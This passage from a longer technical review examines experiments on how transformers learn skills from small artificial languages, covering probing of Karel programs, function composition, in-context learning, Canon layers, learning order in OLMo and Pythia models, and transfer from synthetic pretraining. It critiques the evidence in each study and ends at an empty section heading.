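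Jin and Rinard used Karel, a teaching language from the 1970s in which a robot moves around a grid with obstacles and markers. They kept five instructions (*move*, *turnRight*, *turnLeft*, *putMarker* and *pickMarker*) and left out loops and conditions. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and ran each on five random 8 × 8 grids. A training text consists of the five pairs of starting and final grids, without the grids in between, followed by the program. Each square is one token, so a text contains 640 grid tokens and at most ten instructions.

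Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million weights from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of this text, or nearly six passes over the data. To test it, they gave it 10,000 new sets of grid pairs and had it write a program for each set. A program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right final grids, whether or not it matched the program that had produced them. By the end of training, 92.4 percent of the programs were correct.

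For the first half of training, the network mostly repeated itself, and its accuracy stayed near 10 percent. About a fifth of the way through, for example, it wrote nine *pickMarker* instructions regardless of what the grids showed. In the third quarter, the programs became much more varied, but accuracy only rose to 25 percent. Nearly all the improvement came in the last quarter. As the network became more accurate, its programs became shorter on average than those in the training text, so it was not simply reproducing the kind of program it had read.

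To test whether the network keeps track of the robot, Jin and Rinard recorded the network's activations every 4,000 training steps as it wrote programs. They trained probes to predict three things from these activations: which way the robot faces, how far it is from its starting square, and whether an obstacle is in front of it. Each probe's score is the geometric mean of its three accuracies. At the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2 percent at predicting the state that would result from the instruction the network was about to write. Probes with one and two hidden layers scored 79.1 and 82.3 percent.

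In the second half of training, these scores rose with the share of correct programs (R² = 0.90 for the linear probe). This correlation is less informative than it sounds because it comes from about nine checkpoints of a single run, and any two quantities that improve steadily over that many checkpoints will correlate strongly.

The probes could also predict states that the network had not yet reached. Two instructions ahead, the best probe scored 77.3 percent, while a predictor that is given the true current state and assumes that nothing changes would score 75.6 percent. Jin and Rinard interpret this as evidence that the network represents what it is going to write. One instruction ahead, however, the simple predictor scores 83.9 percent and the probe only 79.2 percent. The probe is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it has to infer the current state, but it can also draw on the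 final grids in the text, which show where the robot will end up.

The final grids may also explain why the network learned so much. After the first pair of grids, a network that has inferred what the program does can predict much of each later final grid. Next-token training therefore rewards the network for inferring the program's effect before it has seen any instructions. Ordinary text seldom comes with such a direct record of its meaning. This limits how far the result applies to other kinds of text, but the result still counts against the hypothesis, which is a universal claim that one counterexample can refute.

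### Separating the network from the probe

A probe can succeed even if the network's activations don't represent the robot's state. The activations might contain only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe, which trains on the robot's true states, might learn to compute the state from that list. Larger probes could do this more easily. Jin and Rinard's main contribution is a way to test this explanation. They changed the meaning of the instructions, recalculated the robot's states for the same programs, and trained new probes to predict the new states from the old activations. The new probes should do as well as the original ones if the activations hold only a list of instructions, but worse if they hold the robot's state under the original meanings.

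They tried two alternatives, which we can call the mirrored and the scrambled language:

| Instruction in the text | Mirrored meaning | Scrambled meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *pickMarker* | unchanged | turn right |
| *putMarker* | unchanged | turn left |
| *turnRight* | turn left | move |
| *turnLeft* | turn right | turn right |
| *move* | unchanged | turn left |

The next table shows the probe scores for the state after the instructions already written. The last three rows come from another experiment in which Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones and made the network read the original random programs instead of writing its own.

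| Final grids | Probe | Original | Mirrored | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | Linear | 64.4 | 59.9 | 54.8 |
| Shown | One hidden layer | 83.6 | 81.6 | 73.4 |
| Shown | Two hidden layers | 85.6 | 83.9 | 82.5 |
| Empty | Linear | 60.5 | 59.8 | 51.5 |
| Empty | One hidden layer | 79.8 | 79.5 | 64.7 |
| Empty | Two hidden layers | 82.5 | 82.4 | 77.7 |

The original meanings always gave the highest score, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the network itself represents the robot's state. The largest differences are between the original and the scrambled language, but the scrambled language is also harder for the probe. Four of its five instructions turn the robot, compared with two in the original, where the two marker instructions don't affect anything the probe has to predict. After eight random instructions, a probe that works from a plain list must track 6.4 turns on average instead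 of 3.2, so it should do worse even if the network represents nothing but the list. The results for the linear probe with empty final grids fit this explanation. The gap was 4 to 25 percentage points for the robot's direction, at most 6 for its position, and close to zero for obstacles.

The mirrored language is a fairer comparison because it has as many turns and moves as the original. Here the gap was 4.5 points for the linear probe and about 2 for the others. But the final grids fit the robot's true path and not its mirror image, so activations that carry some information about those grids would favour the original meanings even if the network never followed the program. When the final grids were empty, the gap shrank to 0.7 points or less.

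Jin and Rinard have two good replies. First, without obstacles, the mirrored path is a reflection of the true one, so a capable probe could work it out from the true path, and the gap should be small even if their conclusion is right. Second, the network never saw empty final grids in training, so its activations on them may not be typical. They also report that the linear probe's small gap in this experiment grew as the network became more accurate. Still, the mirrored language can't separate the two explanations very well, and the scrambled language separates them partly for the wrong reason.

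Exchanging *move* and *pickMarker* might work better. The new language would have as many turns and moves as the original, but the robot's true position would give little information about its position under the new rules. If, with empty final grids, the probe did equally well on both positions, the activations would probably hold only a list. Researchers could also train a second network on the altered language to see whether each network's activations favour the rules it was trained on.

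Jin and Rinard also considered whether the network merely recalls states from its training text. All the training programs have at least six instructions, so they argue that the network can't have seen the state after one to five instructions as a final grid. The best probe still predicted the robot's position in these early states with 75 to 93 percent accuracy. However, some long programs have the same effect as a short one. For example, *turnRight, move, turnLeft, turnRight, turnLeft, turnRight* has six instructions and ends in the same state as *turnRight, move*. The network could therefore have seen many of these early states as final grids, although it would still have had to recognise that the two programs are equivalent. Accuracy on position fell steadily as programs got longer, as one would expect if the network works through a program step by step and sometimes makes a mistake.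 But the linear probe's accuracy on direction jumped from 51.5 percent after five instructions to 59.9 percent after six, the shortest program length in the training data. Jin and Rinard accept this as a sign that the network also recalls some answers.

### Chains of known functions

*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* tested how many combinations of instructions a network has to see before it can handle the rest. Jin and Rinard's results don't show this because they did not hold out particular combinations. When the transformer wrote out every intermediate result, it needed to see at most 100 of the 3,125 chains, and sometimes as few as 30.

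Thirty is close to the smallest number of chains that could work, because the training chains must include every function at least once. Each of the five places in a chain holds one of four functions or stays empty, so a given function has a one in five chance of being in a random chain. The probability that it is missing from all of them is 11 percent for ten random chains and 0.1 percent for 30. The network therefore needed little more than enough chains to include every function.

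However, a network trained on each function only on its own, with the other four places empty, learned the single functions but could not carry out chains. When the researchers added just ten longer chains to the training set, for a total of 31 programs, the network could carry out nearly all 3,125. Similarly, training the LLaMA model of Zhao and colleagues on single writing skills hardly improved its score for three skills at once.

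After training on 50 chains with intermediate results, several of the LSTMs that failed to combine functions scored about 100 percent on those chains, but none scored more than 29 percent on new ones, where random guessing scores 10 percent. A transformer with only one layer could generalise to new chains. Its attention patterns suggest that it did so by applying the same procedure at every step, whatever came before. It attended to the token that names the current function and to the symbol that the function applies to, and the feed-forward part of the layer then produced the result.

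Without intermediate results, the transformer failed on short chains as well as long ones. Even when the chains had only two functions that exchange symbols, a network trained on 500 of the 625 combinations could not carry out the other 125. The network was large enough for the task, since it had 12 layers and the researchers prove that a transformer with as many layers as there are functions can compose them in one pass. Training found a different solution, which fits the chains in the training set and fails on the rest. A theory that predicts a network's skills from what its size allows would get this case wrong.

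The same experiments give mixed evidence for the idea that networks learn simple combinations before complicated ones. When trained on the single functions and a few chains, the network mastered short chains first. When trained on 25 random chains, it improved on long chains first, and with 50 there was no clear order. A plausible explanation is that random training sets contain few short chains. Of the 3,125 chains, only 20 contain exactly one function, while 2,304 contain four or five.

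### The smallest network that can learn to add

If training often misses a solution that a network could represent, adding other tasks might help the network find it. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ListOps, a set of nested list problems such as "the maximum of 3 and the minimum of 7, 4 and 9". The problems used four operations: maximum, minimum, median, and sum modulo 26 (or modulo 10). Networks had to solve the innermost bracket first, write out the simplified problem and continue until one number was left. When they had to answer without writing out these steps, even networks with more than ten million weights failed on problems with three levels of brackets.

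For each of the 15 possible selections of operations, the researchers trained transformers of many sizes and estimated the size at which accuracy on new problems passes 50 percent. To ensure the problems were new, they kept 100 sequences of three numbers out of the training data and put at least one of them in every test problem. This control may be weaker than it looks, because the order of the numbers doesn't affect the result of any of the four operations. Unless the researchers excluded every ordering, a network tested on 7, 4, 9 could have been trained on 9, 4, 7.

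Maximum and minimum needed the smallest networks. Medians roughly doubled the required size, and adding sums to a mixture raised it by about another half. Surprisingly, sums alone needed the largest networks, at least twice as large as any mixture that included sums. Among those mixtures, four operations were easier to learn than three, and three were easier than two. Under the quantization model, every skill takes up the same number of weights, so a network should need more weights for four operations than for one.

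The networks' representations of the 26 numbers suggest a reason. Networks trained on maximum, minimum or median arranged the numbers in order along a line. Those trained on mixtures that included sums also separated odd numbers from even ones. Networks that had learned only sums showed no visible order. Both and colleagues suspect that these networks memorise a 26 × 26 addition table, which has 676 entries.

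They checked this by shuffling the answers in the table, which removes every regularity of addition except that A + B equals B + A. Sums alone were slightly harder to learn than the shuffled version, so a network trained only on sums seems to get no benefit from these regularities. Training on the shuffled table together with maximum and median did not bring the same advantage. Networks trained on this combination never learned the shuffled sums modulo 26. So the benefit depends on how the operations are related, and training on a variety of tasks is not enough.

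The "smallest network" in these experiments is the smallest one that learns the task within a fixed amount of training. A smaller network might still have the capacity for the skill. In networks just above the threshold for sums, the loss stayed flat for long periods, and networks that also trained on maximum and median learned sums in about half as many steps. With more training, smaller networks might learn sums without the other tasks, and training on a mixture might then reduce the required network size by less.

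A second experiment shows that the network's starting point, rather than its size, had kept it from learning sums. The researchers took a three-layer network with roughly 80,000 weights that could not learn sums from scratch. They trained it on maximum and median first, and then, over 1,000 steps, replaced these with sums. It began to learn sums immediately. It gradually forgot maximum and median, but kept the ordered representation of the numbers. This is a problem for any theory that uses only size and data to predict when a skill will appear.

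The first version presents joint training as a fairly general advantage. A revised version, dated February 2026, adds products and many more moduli, and puts more weight on which tasks go together. It reports how much smaller a network can be with joint training, for moduli between 10 and 80:

| Task to learn | Trained together with | Modulus | Reduction in network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | Products | Not prime | 3.6 ± 1.6 times |
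| Products | Maximum | Including primes | 3.3 ± 1.3 times |
| Sums | Products | Prime | 0.85 ± 0.25 times (no benefit) |
| Products | Sums and maximum | Prime | 0.77 ± 0.13 times (larger network needed) |

The proposed explanation is that some tasks have answers that are easier to guess. Modulo 10, 27 percent of all products of two digits are 0 and only 4 percent are 1, so a network can lower its loss by learning the common answers first. It can then learn the special patterns in products of even numbers and multiples of five. Sums don't offer this starting point because they are spread evenly over all ten answers. Products modulo a prime are also spread nearly evenly, apart from a few extra zeros. This explanation fits the first and third rows of the table. It is less clear why adding both sums and maximum makes products harder when adding maximum alone makes them easier, and the researchers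 say there is still no full theory of which tasks are compatible.

The revised version also includes a task without numbers. There are 36 ways to rearrange the objects within two separate groups of three, and the network must combine two such rearrangements. Because the groups don't interact, the full 36 × 36 table of results follows from two 6 × 6 tables. According to the main text, training on the two parts along with the whole reduced the required network size by a factor of five to six. However, an appendix lists 1,100 weights for the mixture and 1,900 for the whole task alone at 90 percent accuracy, a factor of only 1.7. The mixture needs a smaller network in both cases, but the size of the reduction may depend heavily on the accuracy that counts as success.

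Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark found the same thing with parity puzzles, where no network learned a parity of 16 bits without also training on its parts. In both cases, the network could learn the parts quickly and use them later. The model size at which an ability emerges therefore depends partly on the training mixture. If two large models differ in their training text, the smaller one may acquire an ability first.

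### Working out the task from examples

In the experiments on chains and nested lists, a token names each operation. Users of large language models often give a few examples instead, and the model has to work out the task from them. This is called in-context learning. *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) studies a small version of it. Each task is a formula *z* = *ax* + *by*, calculated modulo 29. The network sees a series of examples (*x*, *y*, *z*) and has to predict each *z* without being told *a* and *b*. There are 29² = 841 such tasks. The researchers trained the network on some of them and tested it on the others, with up to 32 examples per series.

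The number of training tasks largely determined what the network learned. A six-layer network trained on few tasks memorised them. Given a new series, it identified which known task fitted the examples, so it could handle new values of *x* and *y* but not new values of *a* and *b*. With 256 or more training tasks, it could solve tasks that were not in the training data, but its accuracy on the training tasks fell. This suggests that it had replaced memorisation with a less reliable general method.

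The researchers identified two general methods. The first looks for an earlier example that is a multiple of the new problem. If (1, 4) gives 14, then (2, 8) must give 28, whatever *a* and *b* are. The second combines several examples. If (1, 4) gives 14 and (1, 5) gives 17, the network can solve (3, 13) by adding twice the first example to the second, which gives 2 × 14 + 17 = 45, or 16 modulo 29.

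These methods succeed on different problems, so a network's answers show which method it uses. The pairs (*x*, *y*), apart from (0, 0), fall into 30 groups of multiples. One random example therefore lets the first method solve only about 3 percent of new problems, and ten examples let it solve about 29 percent. The second method needs only two examples from different groups, and two random examples almost always meet that condition. With a single example, networks with two and four layers both solved just the problems that the first method can solve. With about ten examples, the four-layer network solved almost everything, while the two-layer network still relied on the first method.

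Both methods need multiplication, and the second also needs addition, so He and colleagues describe the better network as one that has learned to combine these skills. Its activations partly support this description. Every number from 1 to 28 is a power of 27 modulo 29, and attention heads in the first layers of the networks arranged the numbers in a circle by their exponents. Multiplying two numbers then only requires adding their positions on the circle. In networks trained on too few tasks, the circles were distorted or absent. The function chains had a list of skills built into the language, but He and colleagues derived theirs from the trained networks, so their experiment doesn't test a prediction about which skills a network needs. They also say they don't understand the role of every component in the deeper networks.

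Every batch contained each training task equally often, with the same values of *x* and *y* for all of them, and the researchers chose the tasks in groups of four according to a fixed pattern. Natural text is not balanced in this way. When the researchers drew the batches at random, the network could not learn any of the tasks. The result shows that a transformer can learn to solve new tasks of this kind, but the number of tasks it needs, 256 out of 841, probably depends on how the data is arranged.

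With 256 training tasks, the six-layer network first improved on new tasks but then lost most of this ability as training continued on the same data. The four-layer network kept much of it, as did the six-layer network when trained on 512 tasks. He and colleagues suggest that a memorising mechanism and a general one compete inside the network, and that a large network trained on a moderate number of tasks has enough capacity for memorising to dominate eventually. Theories in which a network gains a skill once it has seen enough examples don't explain this loss, because they include no mechanism for losing a skill while the examples continue. A researcher who tested only the final checkpoint would have concluded that the six-layer network needs more than 256 tasks to generalise, although it had already generalised earlier in the run.

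## Whether results from small languages hold in large models

How far a result from a small language generalizes depends on what one concludes from it. The same experiment can refute one claim about language models outright and provide almost no evidence about another.

### What a small test can support

Universal claims are the easiest to test, because a single counterexample, even an artificial one, refutes them. One such claim is that next-token training can never lead any network to represent what its text means, whatever the text. If we accept the probes as evidence, the Karel network refutes this claim, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that web text contains too little information about meaning.

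A controlled experiment can show that a cause is sufficient in one setting. In the compositional parity puzzles, networks learned the parity of 16 bits when they also trained on its four parts, and did not learn it otherwise. Including the parts was therefore enough to make the large puzzle learnable, at least for that kind of network and amount of training.

Showing that the same cause is at work in large models takes much more evidence. On the 500 parity puzzles, many sudden drops added up to a smooth average loss. The average loss of large models also falls smoothly, but it would do so even if every skill improved gradually, so we can't use the resemblance to decide which explanation is right. A researcher would have to change how often a skill appears in a large model's training text and measure how long the model takes to learn it. This is feasible for a skill that researchers insert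 themselves, but hardly for pronoun resolution.

Exponents and thresholds are the least likely results to keep their values in large models. Even within one small language, the percolation exponent differed from one task to another, and the effect of frequency on learning time depends on the optimiser. The predicted order of two skills may well hold despite such changes, though the predicted number of steps before a skill appears, such as 5,000, probably won't.

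Failures in small models are also hard to generalise. Some small networks could learn sums only after training on maximum and median, so a large model with a richer training mixture may learn tasks that a small one could not.

### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism that researchers described in small models and then found in large ones is the induction head, which continues repeated text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined transformers ranging from tiny attention-only networks to models with 13 billion weights. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also suddenly got better at using earlier text to predict later text.

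The evidence was stronger in small attention-only models, where the researchers could intervene on the heads and show that these caused most of the improvement. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was weaker, mainly that the heads and the improvement appeared at the same time. The finding carried over from small networks to large ones, but because the small models had also trained on natural text, it is not evidence that results from an artificial language carry over to a natural one.

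Later work confirmed that large models have induction heads but found that they play a smaller role. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared them with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task illustrated by a series of examples, such as translating into French. Learning from a few examples depended mostly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. A mechanism found in small models can therefore also appear in large ones but contribute less to the same skill than another mechanism does.

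### Is learning from examples gradient descent?

A more ambitious theory of in-context learning holds that a transformer reading examples in its prompt carries out gradient descent inside its layers. The theory starts from a neat piece of algebra. Suppose the prompt contains pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ) that follow an unknown linear rule *y* = *w* · *x*. Starting from *w* = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with learning rate η, gives

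*w* = η Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

The prediction for a new *x* is then η Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ · *x*). An attention layer compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then adds up the values from those positions, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Without the usual normalisation of the weights, the layer computes Σ valueᵢ(keyᵢ · query). This equals the prediction, apart from the constant η, if the values are the *y*ᵢ, the keys are the *x*ᵢ and the query is the new *x*.

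Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, built such a layer by hand. They also trained simplified one-layer transformers on many random regression problems, and the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the hand-built one. This is strong evidence that training can find the solution in that setting.

In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) asked whether the result also holds for models trained on ordinary text. They point out that the small networks were trained only on series of examples, whereas a language model picks up in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. The hand-built weights also have properties that the weights of real models lack. One gradient step on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but reordering the examples often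 changes a language model's answer. The researchers also found that prompting LLaMA-7B with examples changed its outputs in different ways from fine-tuning it on the same examples. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is an open hypothesis.

Defenders reasonably reply that the theory concerns a small model represented in the network's activations, so fine-tuning the network's own weights is not quite the right comparison. But nobody has specified what this inner model would be for natural text, and until someone does, the theory makes no prediction that could fail under this defense. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch and colleagues (2023) found that measures used as evidence for the theory gave similar scores for untrained networks, which can't learn from examples. But they also proposed a variant of gradient descent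 that matched in-context learning better. In this variant, the update to each layer uses only information from the layers below, as in a real forward pass.

The interpretation is uncertain even for linear regression. Fu and colleagues (2023) found that trained transformers resembled gradient descent less closely than a faster method that also uses the curvature of the error. On the modular formulas of He and colleagues, the networks seemed to rescale and combine earlier examples instead. The small experiments show that transformers can learn several procedures for using examples, and which one they learn depends on the task and the network.

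### Canon layers from 100 million to 8 billion weights

The most extensive check of small-scale predictions concerns network architecture. A transformer moves information between tokens only through attention, even when a token needs nothing more than its immediate neighbours. Allen-Zhu's Canon layers add a direct connection. If *h*(*t*) is the list of activations at position *t*, a Canon layer replaces it with

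*h*(*t*) + *w*₀*h*(*t*) + *w*₁*h*(*t* − 1) + *w*₂*h*(*t* − 2) + *w*₃*h*(*t* − 3)

where training sets the weights separately for each number in the list. In a transformer this adds at most 0.15 percent to the number of weights. It also makes induction easier, because each token receives information about the one before it without using attention.

The idea for Canon layers came from five artificial tasks in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, where Allen-Zhu trained networks with fewer than 100 million weights. The networks had to follow chains of links, find everything that an item depends on, memorise invented biographies, do arithmetic modulo 23 without writing out the steps, and learn artificial grammars. Canon layers at least doubled the length of the chains that transformers could follow. They also helped linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory so that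 the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

The first check on natural text was disappointing. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, most of the differences between architectures disappeared in the noise, since a change of seed alone could move benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points. Allen-Zhu then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on one or two trillion tokens, at a cost of roughly $100,000 for each of the largest runs. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* compares the results with the predictions:

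| Prediction from the small tasks | Result at 1.3 to 8 billion weights |
|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | Held in all eight matched pairs, by 0.8 to 1.5 points on the average of 13 benchmarks when each model used its best learning rate |
| With Canon layers, the simplest linear model (GLA) matches the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet | Held to within 0.3 points on the average, though Gated DeltaNet kept a lead of one point on MMLU at 8 billion |
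| Among linear models, Canon layers help GLA most, Gated DeltaNet less and Mamba2 least | Held for training loss, but only partly for benchmarks |
| Linear models are worse at retrieving facts from the text in front of them | Held clearly |
| Linear models learn to follow chains of facts more slowly than transformers | Could not be tested |

The result for transformers is the most convincing. At 8 billion weights, the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score with about 28 percent fewer training tokens, and it stayed ahead for much of the run. The ordinary model was also a strong baseline. It scored 2.5 points higher than a model Nvidia had trained on the same data with the same number of tokens. But Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of the seed, so the eight pairs are not independent repetitions. The Canon models also applied the usual position encoding to only a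 quarter of each attention head, so the comparison tests two changes together.

For linear models, the summary in Part 4.2 is a little too favourable in describing the order of benefits as holding at every size. At 3 billion weights, Mamba2 gained 1.2 points on the benchmark average, as much as GLA and more than twice as much as Gated DeltaNet. At 8 billion, the three changes were +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1 points, which are hard to rank without repeated seeds. The large runs also used improved versions of GLA and Gated DeltaNet, so they didn't test exactly the architectures behind the original predictions.

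The retrieval result is much clearer. The models read five people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text, and had to repeat one of the years. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, transformers were at least 99.5 percent accurate, and linear models were between 72 and 98 percent accurate. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model got above 74 percent, while both of the largest transformers stayed above 97 percent. Standard benchmarks don't reveal the linear models' weakness because they mostly test knowledge stored in the weights.

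Allen-Zhu tested whether models could chain facts by giving them three people's birth years, stating that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asking for the birth year of one of these others. Random guessing is right a third of the time, and nearly every model did about that well. The two largest transformers reached about 50 percent, but lost most of this advantage when the text included 500 unrelated tokens. A test cannot show which architecture learns a skill faster if no model has learned it.

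Allen-Zhu had planned to judge the small tasks by the large runs, but he now concludes that the small tasks are better for comparing architectures, since they reveal differences that don't show up in training on natural text. This argument is fair for Canon layers, because the gain that was absent in the 1.3-billion run did appear in the larger runs. But the same argument could be used to excuse any prediction that fails at scale. The claim about chains of facts needs a test that it could fail. One such test would be to mix the same number of two-step questions into the natural training text of transformers and linear models.

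The predictions and the checks come from the same research programme and sole author, so an independent replication would add a lot. The results also provide little evidence about the order in which skills appear. To compare architectures, a researcher trains two networks on the same text, so peculiarities of a small language affect both and may partly cancel out. Testing a theory of learning order involves comparing two skills within one network, where the peculiarities don't cancel out in this way. Results on the small tasks suggested only one claim about order, that Canon layers help a network learn to follow one link, then two, and so on. The large runs couldn't test this claim because the models barely learned to follow two links.

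### The order of learning in natural-text models

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on learning order. Its "implicit curriculum hypothesis" is that language models learn skills in a similar order even when their training text differs, and learn simple skills before the combinations that depend on them. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested this on ten public models from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 checkpoints per model, covering up to the first trillion training tokens.

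The 91 tasks include 53 simple ones, such as copying a string, turning *run* into *running*, naming a country's capital or translating a word. The other 38 are composites, such as turning *run* into *RUNNING*. The test questions therefore have known parts, as in a small language, but the training text is natural, and nobody knows how often it requires each skill.

The researchers counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where a model's accuracy exceeded 80 percent. They calculated the rank correlation between models, which is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.81 across the 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to strings and word forms, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. They learned most of the harder and composite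 tasks last.

These correlations may overstate how similar the learning orders are. All the tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, and some composite tasks, especially those that reverse a word, stayed near zero throughout training. If two models failed to learn the same 40 of 91 tasks and learned the other 51 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be 0.81. With 20 unlearned tasks, it would be 0.52. Part of the measured agreement could therefore reflect which tasks are too hard, and a correlation over only the tasks that both models learned would be more informative.

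The results also depend on the choice of threshold. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached half its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and the lowest was 0.09. They argue that a weak model can reach half of a very low maximum early without having learned anything useful. That is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds, but the hypothesis still holds only for one definition of learning a skill.

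The evidence that composite tasks emerge after their parts is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. In 22 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged before at least one part, and in three of these it emerged before both. All three involve giving the first letter. The test may be responsible, because the simple task is to give the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composite tasks require the first letter of a single word.

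Scoring could also explain many of the 54 cases that fit. An answer to a composite task had to match exactly, so a model with 85 percent accuracy on each of two parts would reach only about 72 percent on the composite if its errors were independent. The parts would then pass the 80 percent threshold before the composite, even if the model needed to learn nothing extra to combine them.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict learning curves from the models' activations. For each task they calculated a function vector, an average of activations on prompts that the model answered correctly. They then predicted the curve for a composite task from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The predicted and actual curves correlated well, with an average *R*² of 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model. But two rising curves can correlate strongly even if one is far too high. When the predictions for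 the largest model used only simple tasks, *R*² barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error grew from 10 to 24 percentage points. The method also needs a model that can already do the task, so it can't forecast when a new skill will appear.

A fairly stable order fits the idea from the small-language theories that networks learn skills one after another, but the study did not measure or change how frequent any skill was. Copying might come first because it is common or easy, or because other skills build on it. Among the LLM360 models, Amber trained mainly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code, yet their correlation was 0.87, higher than that of most pairs within the OLMo-2 or Pythia families. If frequency alone determined the order, we might expect such different mixtures to change it more. The composite tasks that came early also resemble the parity-tree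 results, in which networks often learned a sufficiently frequent puzzle before the one it depended on.

In a smaller study, *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked ten sentence transformations, such as changing active sentences to passive ones. They measured the distance between Pythia-410M's activations for the original and transformed sentences. This distance rose sharply around training step 64,000, which they interpret as a sudden gain in structural knowledge. However, the distance also grows if all activations become larger, as happened between the layers of OLMo-2, so it needs to be corrected for scale before it can support that interpretation.

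Their results on composition agree better with those from small languages. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on some pairs of transformations and tested it on new pairs. It rarely got these exactly right, but did better when given the sentence with the first transformation already applied. Transformers trained on chains of functions similarly needed intermediate results. The fine-tuning set had only about 500 examples per pair, so more data might reduce the difficulty.

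### Training on a small language first

Another kind of evidence comes from weight transfer. Researchers train a network on a small language, then continue training it on natural text and see whether it learns faster than a network that starts from random weights.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues compared four small languages. Three consist of matched brackets: one type of bracket, 64 types that must nest properly, and 64 types that may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". The fourth repeats a random string. They briefly trained a transformer with 160 million weights on one of these languages, then on 665 million tokens of English. All three bracket languages lowered the final loss on English, and the two with 64 types lowered it more than the same amount of extra English did. The copying language didn't help, and training first on random strings raised the loss. A model with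 a billion weights that was first trained on a small language needed 33 percent fewer tokens to reach the same loss as one trained only on English.

Hu and colleagues had predicted that helpful languages would have hierarchical structure and belong to a class that transformers can learn reliably, which they define with a restricted programming language called C-RASP. The results support the first condition, but the evidence for the second is modest, because nested brackets with 64 types fall outside the class and still helped almost as much as crossing brackets. The prediction could have failed, so the experiment does test a theory, but the theory is about which structures are useful for English. A network could reuse its bracket-matching attention heads for English grammar whether or not it learns skills in order of frequency.

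Some of the benefit may not come from structure. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained small transformers on brackets, cellular automata and simple procedures such as removing repeated symbols. Before training the models further on a new task, they shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys any mechanism. Most of the gain disappeared for addition and for finding a fact in a long text, but some remained for language modelling and sorting, so part of the gain probably came from better-sized weights.

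The useful parts also differ between tasks. In one case, accuracy at finding a fact was about 19 percent when the whole network was transferred and about 99 percent when only the attention layers were. Nested brackets helped with this task and crossing brackets didn't, although crossing brackets worked at least as well as nested ones for English. Shinnick and colleagues say they have no basic explanation for why particular data helps with particular skills.

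It is unclear how much of the advantage lasts through long training. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) reports the longest run so far. It trained a model with 254 million weights on formal logical derivations, such as concluding *Q* from *P* and "if *P* then *Q*", and then on about 100 billion tokens of English. The model's final perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was 11.07, compared with 11.18 for a model trained only on English. The difference in loss is only 0.01 nats per token.

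On 17 of the simple and composite tasks from the implicit curriculum study, the difference was larger. The model that started with logic finished at 87.4 percent accuracy, compared with 80.3 percent for the one that started with brackets and 77.3 percent for the one trained only on English. Cheng and colleagues also report that the logic-first model reached 80 percent with 36 billion fewer tokens than the English-only model. But the English-only model finished below 80 percent, so either it had reached that level earlier and fallen back, or the figure only measures how much of the run was left when the logic-first model reached it. The selection of tasks is also a problem, because the researchers kept only those on which at least one model with symbolic training had reached 80 percent. This excludes any task that only the English-only model learned well.

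Other results are less favourable. *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) tested published procedural data on networks with only 0.69 million weights. After 10,000 steps on the target text, networks first trained on this data had slightly higher perplexity than networks with random starting weights on three of four datasets, and lower perplexity on one. Gu and colleagues got better results by having a language model repeatedly rewrite the data-generating program, keeping each version that improved performance on the target text. Perplexity was 0.78 to 1.55 points lower than with other synthetic data after 2,000 steps, but only 0.06 to 0.14 points lower after 20,000. Because the search keeps any program that improves performance, whatever the reason, its success doesn't support any particular theory of why the data helps.

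Freezing most of a network's weights gives an idea of how much it learned from English itself. Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025), in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, trained networks with 8 million weights on three bracket languages. They then froze everything except the weights that represent individual words, which they trained on English. The loss on simple English stories was 2.4 to 2.8 nats, compared with 1.2 for a network trained on English from the start. Training the last layer as well lowered the loss to between 2.0 and 2.4. The comparison is rough because the partly frozen networks saw only 13 million tokens of English, but bracket structure supplied a small part of what they needed.

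Weight transfer therefore shows that small languages and English share structure that a transformer can use, though the benefit is mostly a head start. Transfer doesn't show whether the network learned the two languages in the same way, so a theory of learning order could be wrong even if every one of these experiments succeeded.

### Isolated causes and natural text

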